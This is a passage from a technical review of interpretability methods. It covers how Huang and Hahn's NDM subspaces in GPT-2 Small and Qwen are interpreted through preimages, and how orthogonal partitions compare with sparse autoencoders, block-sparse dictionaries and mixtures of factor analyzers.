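where cos_A and cos_B are their similarities in the two subspaces. If a is ten times b, two activations that are identical in A and exactly opposite in B still have a joint similarity of 0.98. The joint preimage would show only the information in A, although an attention head in a later layer might read only from B.

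Cosine similarity suits feature groups because it ignores length. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a weak *rock* and a strong *rock* have a similarity of 1. But the search misses any information that the model stores only in the length. It also measures closeness differently from training, which uses NDM's Euclidean distance. By that measure, two activations of lengths 10 and 50 are far apart even if they point the same way.

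A cosine similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees, and 28% of a retrieved activation's squared length is then perpendicular to the query. At 0.7, a threshold Huang and Hahn used in several cases, the angle is 46 degrees and the perpendicular share is 51%. At that threshold, the features the examples share may account for only about half of what the subspace encodes.

### One token in four subspaces

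Huang and Hahn's main example is the token *a* in a passage containing "copyrighted work under a different licence". The table lists what the retrieved inputs have in common for *a* and its two neighbors after layer 4.

| Subspace | Dimensions | *under* | *a* | *different* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | Current token *under* | Current token *a* | Current token *different* |
| 6 | 64 | Previous tokens *copyrighted* and *work* | Previous token *under* | Previous token *a* |
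| 7 | 32 | Position near 117 | Position near 118 | Position near 119 |
| 8 | 32 | Software licenses and permission | Licenses and permission | Software development |

Each subspace encodes the same kind of information for all three tokens, and only the value changes. The same is true in other passages, where subspace 7 gave positions near 384 and 565 for two other tokens, and subspace 8 gave technical descriptions of medical or physical processes for one token and online advertisements for another. When Huang and Hahn raised the threshold to 0.99 for subspace 7, the retrieved positions were very close to the query's, so the subspace encodes position quite precisely.

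Some readings are less clear. For the token *licence* in subspace 2, too few inputs passed the usual threshold, so Huang and Hahn lowered it to 0.75. They think this subspace encodes more than the current token. For *under* in subspace 6, they lowered the threshold to 0.7. Some of the retrieved inputs had *work* among the previous tokens and others had *COPYRIGHT*, which suggests that the subspace encodes both words together.

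### All 11 subspaces of layer 4

Huang and Hahn tried to interpret every subspace at this layer:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | Recent tokens, sometimes a whole phrase |
| 1 | 128 | Recent tokens |
| 2 | 96 | Mostly just the exact current token |
| 3 | 96 | Recent tokens |
| 4 | 64 | Whether the current token is a repetition |
| 5 | 64 | Recent tokens |
| 6 | 64 | Previous token, with almost nothing about the current one |
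| 7 | 32 | Position |
| 8 | 32 | Topic, or the main thing the text describes |
| 9 | 32 | No clear reading |
| 10 | 32 | No clear reading |

Nine of the 11 subspaces have an interpretation, but five of those (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5) encode the last few tokens, usually one or two. Together, these five take up 512 of the 768 dimensions.

Huang and Hahn found small differences between the subspaces. In the phrase *for a while*, subspace 0 encodes the current token at *for* and at *a*, but the whole phrase at *while*. They suggest that the model sometimes merges a common phrase into one unit. For the token *John*, subspace 0 retrieved first names in texts that mention more than one name, while subspace 1 retrieved only *John*.

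The merging rule allows this much overlap, even though the method looks for independent subspaces. As calculated earlier, two 128-dimensional subspaces merge only if they share more than 10.24 nats. The current token carries less information than that, because a few common tokens make up much of any text. Subspaces 0 and 1 could therefore both identify the current token completely and still stay separate.

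The subspaces might also encode different properties of a token, such as its meaning and its grammatical class. We can't always tell from preimages which property a subspace encodes. If every retrieved input has the same token, any of that token's properties might have made the activations similar.

### A reading that depends on the input

Subspace 4 encodes different things for different inputs. When the current token is fairly uncommon and has already occurred in the text, the retrieved inputs have various current tokens that also repeat earlier ones. This happened for *water* in a passage that mentions water several times. For *ac*, which had not occurred before in its passage, the retrieved inputs shared the current token.

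The repetition signal could be useful to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Huang and Hahn offer two explanations for the change. The subspace may have a default state that the repetition signal overwrites, or NDM may have failed to separate a repetition variable from a current-token variable.

The lengths of the activations could help decide between these explanations, but Huang and Hahn do not report them for this subspace. If activations without repetition are very short, a small trace of token information could determine their direction even though it hardly affects later layers. If they are about as long as the others, the subspace probably mixes two variables.

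### Subspaces where most activations point the same way

In subspace 9, nearly all activations have a similar direction, so a search returns most of the database and shows nothing specific to the query. As mentioned earlier, the end-of-text token's activation in this subspace has a length of about 2,000. Ordinary activations are much shorter, particularly in the middle of a word that spans several tokens. Huang and Hahn found no convincing rule for the length. Many activations in subspace 10 also share a direction, but fewer than in subspace 9.

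A large constant part in every activation would produce this pattern. Suppose the constant part has length 20, and each activation adds its own part of length 5, perpendicular to the constant and to the other activations' parts. Any two activations then have a similarity of 400/425 = 0.94, which passes the 0.85 threshold even though everything specific to them differs. Subtracting the average activation before searching would remove the constant, but Huang and Hahn do not mention doing this. It would not fully solve the problem, because most of the variance in subspace 9 lies along the shared direction.

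The huge value at the end-of-text token resembles the "massive activations" described by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few coordinates in many language models have values above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the typical size. These values hardly depend on the input and work like constants. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token of a sequence. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) also found them there in GPT-2 Small, with values at later positions typically about 100 times smaller. GPT-2 marks the beginning and end of a text with the same special token, so Huang and Hahn's end-of-text tokens may have been first in their sequences.

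Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the massive values to the first position rather than to the token there. In GPT-2 Small, later tokens direct about 56% of their attention to the first position. That share stayed the same when the researchers removed the first token's embedding, but fell to 2% when they replaced the first position's signal with the second's.

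Massive activations also wouldn't explain why ordinary tokens share a direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the activation with massive values keeps nearly the same direction across inputs, but this finding covers only the one token with those values. Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Outlier features would better explain the direction ordinary tokens share, but in the two Llama 2 models that Sun and colleagues checked, the outlier features were in different coordinates from the massive activations.

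None of these works examines NDM's subspaces, so the link remains a guess. Huang and Hahn's published rotations would allow a quick test. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the massive values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. For each coordinate, summing the squared entries of its column of R over the rows for subspace 9 gives the share of that coordinate that lies in the subspace. This share would average 4% for a random 32-dimensional subspace, so values near 100% would strongly support the link.

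A subspace can affect the model's computation even if its content is hard to interpret. The layer-8 subspace with the largest patching effect for the position of the repeated name shows the same pattern as subspace 9. Huang and Hahn suggest it may carry a more general signal not to attend to certain parts of the text. The inputs that trigger such a signal might have no words or topic in common, which would make the signal hard to recognize from a preimage.

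### The 13 subspaces of layer 9

Huang and Hahn also tried to interpret every subspace of layer 9:

| Subspaces | Dimensions | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 8 | 128, 96, 96, 64, 32 | Nearby text, often a whole clause |
| 4 | 64 | Output of induction heads |
| 5 | 64 | Topic, or the main thing the text describes |
| 6 | 64 | A syntactic role of the current token |
| 7 | 32 | Position |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 32 each | No clear reading |

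The paper's written list gives subspace 6 32 dimensions, but its patching data give 64, the only value that makes the subspace sizes add up to 768.

Position and topic again have their own subspaces, but none is specifically for the previous token or for repetition. The subspaces for nearby text cover longer stretches than those in layer 4. Subspace 6 groups tokens by properties such as being the subject or being at the start or end of a clause, though Huang and Hahn warn that these groups may not match human grammatical categories.

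In ordinary text, the preimages of subspace 4 share whatever token the induction heads have copied, such as *10* or the word fragment *ant*. The starting year in the year test is one example of such a token. Subspace 4 had by far the largest effect in that patching test, so without the preimages we might conclude that it stores years.

The interpretation of subspace 4 is still approximate. For one query that encoded the year ending *79*, Huang and Hahn had to lower the threshold to 0.7 before prompts with the same year appeared. They conclude that the subspace also encodes a little of the surrounding text. Another query seemed to combine *activities* and *performance*, and inputs with only one of the two words were less similar to it.

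The paper also reports a subspace in layer 6 whose preimages sometimes share a token that induction heads copied. Its two examples were deliberately chosen because they are clear. In many other cases, induction was not active and the activation mostly encoded the current token, or the database contained too few matches.

In layer 9, the four subspaces without a clear interpretation make up 17% of the dimensions but hold about 43% of the variance, based on the published variances. Extreme activations may inflate the 43%, since subspace 10 shows the same shared direction as subspace 9 in layer 4. Even so, counting subspaces or dimensions could understate how much of the residual stream remains unexplained.

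Huang and Hahn note that the subspaces with no clear interpretation tend to be quite independent of the others. NDM may therefore have separated them correctly. They suggest that these subspaces may be hard to interpret because of problems with the partition, or because some of the model's variables are too abstract to recognize from inputs.

### Retrieved knowledge in Qwen

Huang and Hahn also read subspaces 2 and 6 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the strongest effects on recalling stored knowledge in the knowledge-conflict experiment. They randomly paired Nobel laureates whose fields the model knew and wrote 250 prompts, each with two true statements. They stored the activations from these prompts and from 2,000 MiniPile passages together.

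Subspace 2 encodes knowledge about the current name. When only part of a name has appeared, the retrieved inputs have in common only that they contain a first name or part of a name. Once enough of the name has appeared to identify an economist, the retrieved inputs all contain names of economists.

Subspace 6 encodes knowledge carried over from an earlier name. In one prompt, the first laureate had won the prize in literature and the second statement began with *Kenneth*, which does not identify the second laureate by itself. At that token, the subspace still encoded *Literature*. It also encoded the previous laureate's field at ordinary tokens such as *Nobel*, *Prize* and the period.

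From these examples, Huang and Hahn suggest that an MLP may retrieve a fact and write it to subspace 2 at the name. Attention heads may then copy it to later tokens, where it arrives in a subspace like 6 in a later layer. They think this happens repeatedly across the middle layers, but say more rigorous experiments are needed to confirm it.

The patching results left open whether subspace 2 contains the retrieved fact or only the name that the model uses to look it up. The economist example favors the fact, because the shared information is the field, not the name. But the reading required a threshold of 0.7, and Huang and Hahn think the subspace also encodes other information. The examples cover only laureates' fields, so we don't know whether subspace 2 contains other facts. For subspace 6, some preimages had no clear interpretation, perhaps because knowledge about a partly recognized name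 had mixed with knowledge about the previous name.

### How reliable the readings are

Huang and Hahn made all these readings themselves. They say preimages are interpretable "most of the time", but report no rate, no test of whether independent readers would agree, and no blind or automated scores. Their web application lets others inspect preimages for GPT-2 Small, but not for Qwen.

A program could easily score several of these interpretations without human judgment. For subspace 6 in layer 4, it could count how many retrieved inputs have the same previous token as the query, and for subspace 7, it could measure how far their positions differ. For topics and syntactic roles, one could show a reader a proposed interpretation and ask which new inputs belong to the preimage. A language model could do much of this work. Huang and colleagues had Claude 3 interpret preimages from a small transformer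 that adds three-digit numbers, and it identified the main information in almost all cases.

It would also be useful to compare these readings with readings of random subspaces of the same sizes, but Huang and Hahn do not report this comparison. Projecting activations onto a random 96-dimensional subspace roughly preserves their cosine similarities, so its preimages should resemble those of the whole space, which Huang and Hahn say may simply share the same recent tokens. Random subspaces might therefore also appear to encode recent tokens, so the five layer-4 subspaces that encode them are weak evidence that NDM found the right partition.

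Random subspaces are much less likely to isolate position or the previous token. The evidence is strongest for the previous-token subspace, because it also stood out in the patching test.

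## How a partition differs from an overcomplete dictionary

Most researchers who decompose activations without labels use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of partitions. An SAE's dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions. In 2026, several groups published methods that lie between the two approaches, with dictionaries made of small subspaces.

### Two models of an activation

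A partition writes an activation as an exact sum,

h = Σₛ Rₛᵀ ĥ⁽ˢ⁾,

where Rₛ is again the rows of R for block s. All S parts are present on every token, and their dimensions add up to d. An SAE writes the activation as an approximate sum,

h ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ,

where the dⱼ are m fixed directions, with m much larger than d, and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero. An encoder computes the strengths from h. In the classic version, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to Σⱼ|aⱼ|, which pushes most strengths to zero. Newer TopK versions simply keep the k largest strengths.

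A partition's components sum exactly to the activation even when the subspaces come from a random rotation, so exact reconstruction is no evidence that the partition is right. NDM therefore needs neighbor distances as its training signal. SAE training can rely on reconstruction because a few active directions can closely reproduce the activations only if the dictionary suits those activations. However, an SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and any analysis of its features leaves out whatever the SAE missed.

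### How many parts fit into 768 dimensions

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has room for at most 24 perpendicular subspaces of 32 dimensions, or 256 of three dimensions. This limits how many variables can have their own subspace, but not how many values each variable can take. For example, the 96-dimensional subspace for the current token in layer 4 has to represent about 50,000 distinct tokens.

An overcomplete dictionary can have more parts than an orthogonal partition because only parts that are active together need to avoid interfering. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) considers a dictionary made of blocks with b dimensions each. The contributions of k active blocks can stay separate only if k × b is at most d, the dimension of the residual stream. This limits how many blocks can be active on one token, but not how many the dictionary can contain. *Subspace-Aware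 Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) trains such a dictionary on GPT-2 Small, with 4,096 blocks of six dimensions and 20 active on each token. The active blocks need only 120 of the 768 dimensions. An orthogonal partition could contain at most 128 blocks of this size.

The limit on the number of blocks matters more when a model has many variables and uses each one rarely. The current token and the position have a value everywhere, so reserving space for them permanently makes sense. But the month in a date or the key of a piece of music matters only in some texts. If a model has thousands of such variables, a partition has to put many of them in the same block, while a dictionary can give each one its own directions.

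The extra capacity makes it harder to tell which parts are present. In a partition, one matrix multiplication gives every subspace activation. In an overcomplete dictionary, different combinations of parts can produce nearly the same activation. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a guarantee for dictionaries with known blocks and activations without noise. A greedy search finds the correct s active blocks if

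s < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks.

With 4,096 blocks of six perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.036. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active blocks, fewer than the 20 in this model. Because the guarantee allows for the worst case, the search may often succeed anyway, but we can't be sure that it selects the blocks the language model used.

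### Changing a variable or a feature

Suppose an activation encodes that the previous token is *John*, and we want the model to continue as if it were *Mary*. With a partition, we replace the activation's component in the previous-token subspace with the component from a text where that token is *Mary*. The same operation works for any pair of tokens.

In an SAE, "previous token is John" and "previous token is Mary" are separate features. Huang and Hahn point out that if we only switch on the *Mary* feature, the activation encodes both names, and if we only switch off the *John* feature, it encodes no previous token at all. Replacing John with Mary requires both changes, so we have to find the right feature to remove among the many active ones, and an SAE doesn't record which features exclude each other. The *John* feature is also irrelevant in texts without that name, so testing how the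 model uses previous tokens would require patching a great many features one by one. For these reasons, Huang and Hahn did not score individual SAE features in their patching tests.

A dictionary is better for smaller changes. We can weaken or remove one feature without choosing a replacement, and the other features keep their strengths. Overwriting a whole block of a partition replaces everything in it. For example, patching the layer-9 subspace for the starting year also changes the small amount of information it seems to encode about the surrounding text.

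Interpretation involves a similar trade-off. Huang and Hahn expect a single SAE feature to be about as easy to interpret as a single preimage. But somebody has to inspect every SAE feature separately, while a few preimages usually give an idea of what a whole subspace encodes.

One could also train an SAE inside each subspace. Huang and Hahn expect that if the SAE allowed only one active feature at a time, its features would lie at the centers of clusters of activations, making them roughly equivalent to preimages. This should work well for a subspace that holds one variable, but if a subspace mixed two variables, each feature would have to represent a combination of their values.

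### Circuits over subspaces

Huang and Hahn mainly hope that researchers can use partitions to describe circuits that hold for every input. Circuits built from SAE features usually describe one text at a time, because different features are active in different texts. Building them also usually involves replacing some of the model's activations or MLPs with approximate reconstructions. A partition leaves the model unchanged and has the same subspaces at every token.

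To see how this would work, consider an attention head that compares the activations at positions i and j. Apart from scaling, its attention score is hᵢᵀMhⱼ, where the matrix M depends only on the head's weights. If we write both activations as sums over subspaces, the score becomes

Σₛ Σₜ (ĥᵢ⁽ˢ⁾)ᵀ (Rₛ M Rₜᵀ) ĥⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾.

Each small matrix RₛMRₜᵀ describes how the head compares subspace s at one position with subspace t at another. NDM found 11 subspaces after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, so each head in layer 5 has 121 such matrices. For an induction head, we expect a large matrix between the current-token subspace at position i and the previous-token subspace at position j. A similar calculation with the head's output weights shows which subspaces it writes to.

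The same calculation works for pairs of SAE features, and the results also depend only on the weights. But a dictionary of 24,576 directions has about 604 million ordered pairs, and only the pairs whose features are active matter for a given input. Researchers therefore have to choose between describing all the pairs, which covers every input, and describing only the active ones, which covers a single input.

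Huang and Hahn proposed subspace circuits as future work. They hope such circuits could lead to a source-code-like explanation of a model, with subspaces as the variables. They compare these to the variables in RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers compute.

This plan faces several obstacles. Before a head reads an activation, the model rescales it by a factor that depends on all the subspaces. MLPs are nonlinear, so we can't break them down into pairs of subspaces in the same way. Every layer has its own partition, so we would have to work out how one layer's subspaces correspond to the next layer's. And a variable in the circuit might not always mean the same thing, as with the layer-4 subspace that encodes repetition only for some inputs. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that the current version of NDM may not be good enough for this plan.

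### Building a partition from SAE features

To compare NDM with SAEs on the same patching tests, Huang and Hahn converted SAE features into an orthogonal partition. They adapted a method that Joshua Engels and colleagues had used in 2024 to look for multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues grouped similar SAE features into clusters, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and inspected the main directions of the result. Huang and Hahn turned this into a procedure that fills the whole space:

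1. Cluster the SAE's features by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. Sort the clusters, either by the average similarity of their features or by size.
3. For the first cluster, run the SAE on many activations and reconstruct each one using only the features in that cluster. Discard the reconstructions that are zero.
4. Remove any part of these reconstructions that lies along directions earlier clusters have already taken.
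5. Find the main directions of what remains. Keep those whose singular value is more than a set fraction (1%, 3% or 10%) of the largest, and make them a new subspace.
6. Continue with the next cluster until the subspaces fill the whole space. If the clusters run out first, add the remaining directions.

Some of these choices may put the SAE-based partition at a disadvantage. Cosine similarity is a questionable way to find features that belong to the same variable. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the directions for *rock* and *paper* have a cosine of −0.5, while those for *rock* and *heads* have a cosine of 0, so a method that joins similar directions would treat *rock* as closer to *heads* than to *paper*. The problem should be less extreme in a language model, where a variable can have many values and some of their directions are similar. But the method could still split one variable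 across several clusters.

The order of the clusters also affects the partition. If two clusters share a direction, only the earlier one's subspace includes it. Early subspaces can also include many weak directions, which may be why much of the partition's patching effect came from large subspaces. With 100 clusters and the 10% cutoff, sorting the clusters by size instead of similarity raised the overall patching score from 0.45 to 0.56.

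Huang and Hahn also ignored clusters with three or fewer features and tested only partitions with 5 to 50 subspaces, partly to save computation. One of their two clustering methods, which connected each feature to its nearest neighbors, produced a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, so none of its partitions qualified. The other method, spectral clustering, produced qualifying partitions in 13 of 24 settings.

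The conversion also removes the dictionary's main advantage, because it forces thousands of overlapping directions into a few perpendicular subspaces. NDM's higher patching score is therefore evidence that the method finds better partitions, but not that a partition describes GPT-2 better than the original SAE does.

### Why single directions fragment a feature

SAEs have their own weakness when a feature needs more than one dimension. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the activations for month names form a ring in Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each SAE feature has only one direction, so an SAE has to describe the ring with several separate features.

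They give two reasons why this collection can become large. The first is geometric. Suppose the activations fill a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one direction at a time. Each direction covers the points near its line, on both sides of the circle. To keep the error below 0.1, we need 16 directions, and to keep it below 0.01, we need 158. If two directions can be active together, two are enough for the whole circle, with no error. For a feature with D dimensions that fills at least a small region of directions, and at most k < D active directions, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number needed grows at least as fast as

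(1/ε)^((D − k)/k),

where ε is the allowed error relative to the feature's strength. With D = 6 and k = 1, reducing the error tenfold multiplies this bound by 100,000.

The second reason is the penalty on the strengths. Suppose the dictionary already has two perpendicular directions that span the circle's plane. A point halfway between them needs a strength of 0.71 along each, so the penalty applies to a total of 1.41. A new direction pointing at it would need a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, unless the penalty is too strong, adding any new direction in the feature's space lowers the average loss, even though the existing directions can already reconstruct every point. Training therefore favors adding more directions, and the SAE does not mark them as parts of the same feature.

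This second result doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. But TopK SAEs can fragment features too if they allow too few active directions. In tests on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the SAE's reconstruction of a feature. When they reduced the number of active directions from 64 to 32, this count rose from about 32 to 647 for 16-dimensional features, and reconstruction got worse. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed at about eight.

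A partition avoids both problems because it places no limit on how many coordinates can be active within a block. The whole ring of months can lie in one subspace, although NDM's units are so large that the ring would share its subspace with other information.

### Dictionaries of blocks

Fel and colleagues, and independently Dalili and Mahdavi, proposed a compromise that keeps the large dictionary but fills it with small subspaces, called blocks, instead of single directions. An activation is then approximately the sum of a few vectors, each from a different block and free to lie anywhere in it. In the simplest version, an encoder computes b coordinates for every block, keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero. Because the selection depends only on length, the choice of axes inside a block is arbitrary, as it is in a partition.

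Fel and colleagues call their versions block-sparse featurizers. In one of them, the directions within each block are perpendicular and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. An orthogonal partition is a special case of this version in which every block is always active, the blocks are perpendicular to one another, and their dimensions add up to d. In general, the blocks may overlap, so correlated variables don't have to occupy perpendicular subspaces.

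In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested their method on artificial data in which each point was the sum of a few known shapes, such as circles, spheres and single directions. For every shape, they measured how much of its contribution the best-matching block recovered. The three versions of their method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance, close to the best possible 99%. An SAE recovered 53%, even though they let it combine as many of its best directions as a block has dimensions. Since the data were exactly the kind of sum the method assumes, the test measures whether the method can recover such structure, not whether real activations have it.

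They took real activations from DINOv3, a vision model. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error alone couldn't determine the best block size. They used description length instead, which is the total number of bits needed to transmit an activation with an acceptable error. These bits specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself.

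The first item explains much of the advantage of blocks. Specifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂(G choose k) bits. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary, choosing 20 of 4,096 blocks takes about 179 bits. For an SAE with the same number of directions, choosing 120 of 24,576 would take about 1,089 bits. A partition needs no bits for this because its blocks are always active, but its code must include coordinates for all 768 dimensions.

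In DINOv3, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues then measured the blocks' stable rank to estimate how many dimensions they actually use. Stable rank is roughly a block's total variance divided by its variance along the direction in which it varies most, so a circle has a stable rank of 2. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average stable rank over 32,000 blocks was about 3.

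A typical block may need more than three dimensions even if its stable rank is about three. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, Fel and colleagues found a block that represents the orientation of curves. It combines several circular patterns, and the three strongest hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each pattern occupies a plane, so these three together need six dimensions. But if the variance is spread evenly within each plane, the block's stable rank is only about 3.4.

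The results for vision may not carry over to language. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that visual concepts may have few dimensions because images show a three-dimensional world. They suspect that blocks would be the wrong assumption for language, and cite *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which questions whether independent directions can capture how language unfolds over time. The same doubt applies to NDM, which ignores token order.

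### Blocks in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi tested blocks on language models. Their method, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, adds a penalty that shrinks dimensions a block doesn't need. In a simplified setting with one feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best solution puts the whole feature into one block. The proof doesn't cover activations that combine several features.

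They compared it with three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small. All the models had 24,576 directions, the same training text and about 120 active coordinates per token.

| Measure | Blocks | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying a family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
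| Score of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption means that the main features for a property stay weak or inactive on some inputs while other features represent the property instead. Lower absorption is better. The concept families include weekdays, countries, colors and animals. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well a model identifies members of a family by selecting the one block, or up to six SAE features, that best detected the family, then training a classifier on that selection to predict which member was present.

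Blocks kept families together much better than SAE features did, but part of this advantage comes from how the tests worked. For families, the absorption test scored a block as one unit but each SAE feature separately, which put an SAE that spread weekdays over six features at a disadvantage. In the member test, both methods had six coordinates, but Dalili and Mahdavi chose the SAE features by how well they detected the family as a whole. A feature that responds only to *Monday* would identify that day perfectly but detect weekdays in general poorly. The first-letter result is more convincing because that test scored individual coordinates for both methods.

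The reconstruction was less accurate, however, and lost 1.3% of the model's performance instead of 0.3%. Blocks were also slightly harder to describe in words. One six-dimensional block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. A short explanation may not cover all of these well.

When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the block size from six dimensions to two, the absorption of families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best SAE. This suggests that some families in GPT-2 need more than two dimensions, but far fewer than the 32 in NDM's smallest blocks.

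An experiment on Mistral-7B also tested whether the model uses the blocks, focusing on the one that best separated month names from other words. In prompts where the next word should be a month, removing that block's part of the activation lowered the probability of a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding the block's typical contribution at double strength raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The results for weekdays were similar.

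The model still predicted a month with 40.9% probability, so the block doesn't contain everything the model uses for this prediction. A partition can also split a variable across several blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight blocks that responded to month names, compared with 77 features in an existing SAE. The two strongest accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' total response.

### Regions instead of subspaces

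Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space in a different way. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, partitions the activations themselves into regions, like countries on a map. Each region k has a center μₖ and its own small set of directions Wₖ, and an activation in that region is

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

The coordinates z give the activation's position within the region. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

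In the example of the hand and the coin, NDM would find two subspaces, while a mixture with a region for every cluster would need six regions, one for each combination. Each added independent variable multiplies the number of combinations, so a mixture can't have a region for every combination of token, previous token, position and topic. Some variables have to determine the region, and the ten directions have to cover as much of the rest as they can.

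The regions found by Shafran and colleagues fit this description. Some contain a single word in different contexts, such as *National*, and others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. In Gemma, most regions in the larger mixtures were single-word regions, while in Llama, most covered broad themes even with 32,000 regions. Within a single-word region, the directions often distinguished the word's contexts. In the *National* region, for example, one direction pointed toward sports leagues and another toward committees and congresses.

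Fel and colleagues tested this method on their artificial sums of shapes, where it recovered only 38% of the variance. The mixture models each activation as coming from one region, so its weights represent uncertainty about which region is correct, not the presence of several parts at once. When they used the same learned subspaces but allowed several to contribute fully, recovery rose to 88%. So the mixture had found most of the right subspaces but could not add them together.

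The method nevertheless did well on practical tests in language models. One benchmark requires changing one piece of information that the model uses, such as a city's continent, by changing only selected parts of the model's activation. The table shows the accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, including results for a version of the method that used only the centers of the regions.

| Information | SAE | Mixture | Mixture, centers only | DAS |
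|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The mixture beat the SAE on all four tasks and came close to DAS, a supervised method, on some. The centers alone were enough for facts about cities, but not for the position of an answer. This result fits the idea that regions capture the dominant variable and local directions capture others.

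The comparison with SAEs isn't completely even. Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture on the benchmark's training examples but took the SAE scores from earlier published results. Both methods needed labeled examples to select which parts to change, so only the decomposition was unsupervised.

Shafran and colleagues also found that people could interpret 96% of the mixture's decomposition and 29% of the SAEs', when each part was weighted by its size. However, the mixture has only two parts to interpret, a region and a position within it. The criteria also differed, since an SAE feature counted as interpretable only if its existing description matched the text.

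### The missing comparison with NDM

No one seems to have published a direct comparison of NDM with any of these three methods. Shafran and colleagues cite NDM but did not test it, and the other two groups compared their methods mainly with SAEs.

GPT-2 Small would be a convenient place to start. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their blocks on the activations that enter layer 7, and Huang and Hahn trained a partition on the same activations, taken after layer 6. One of the patching tests changes the position of the repeated name at this site. If the clean and corrupted inputs activate the same blocks, we can overwrite a block just as we would in a partition. If they activate different blocks, we have to remove one block and add another, as with *John* and *Mary*.

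RAVEL's benchmark on facts about cities would be less suitable. Huang and Hahn used the RAVEL dataset for their knowledge-conflict experiment, but they deliberately did not use it in the intended way. A city's country nearly always determines its continent, so the two variables share a lot of information, and NDM might merge their subspaces. NDM could therefore score poorly on separating country from continent even if it had found the most independent subspaces available.
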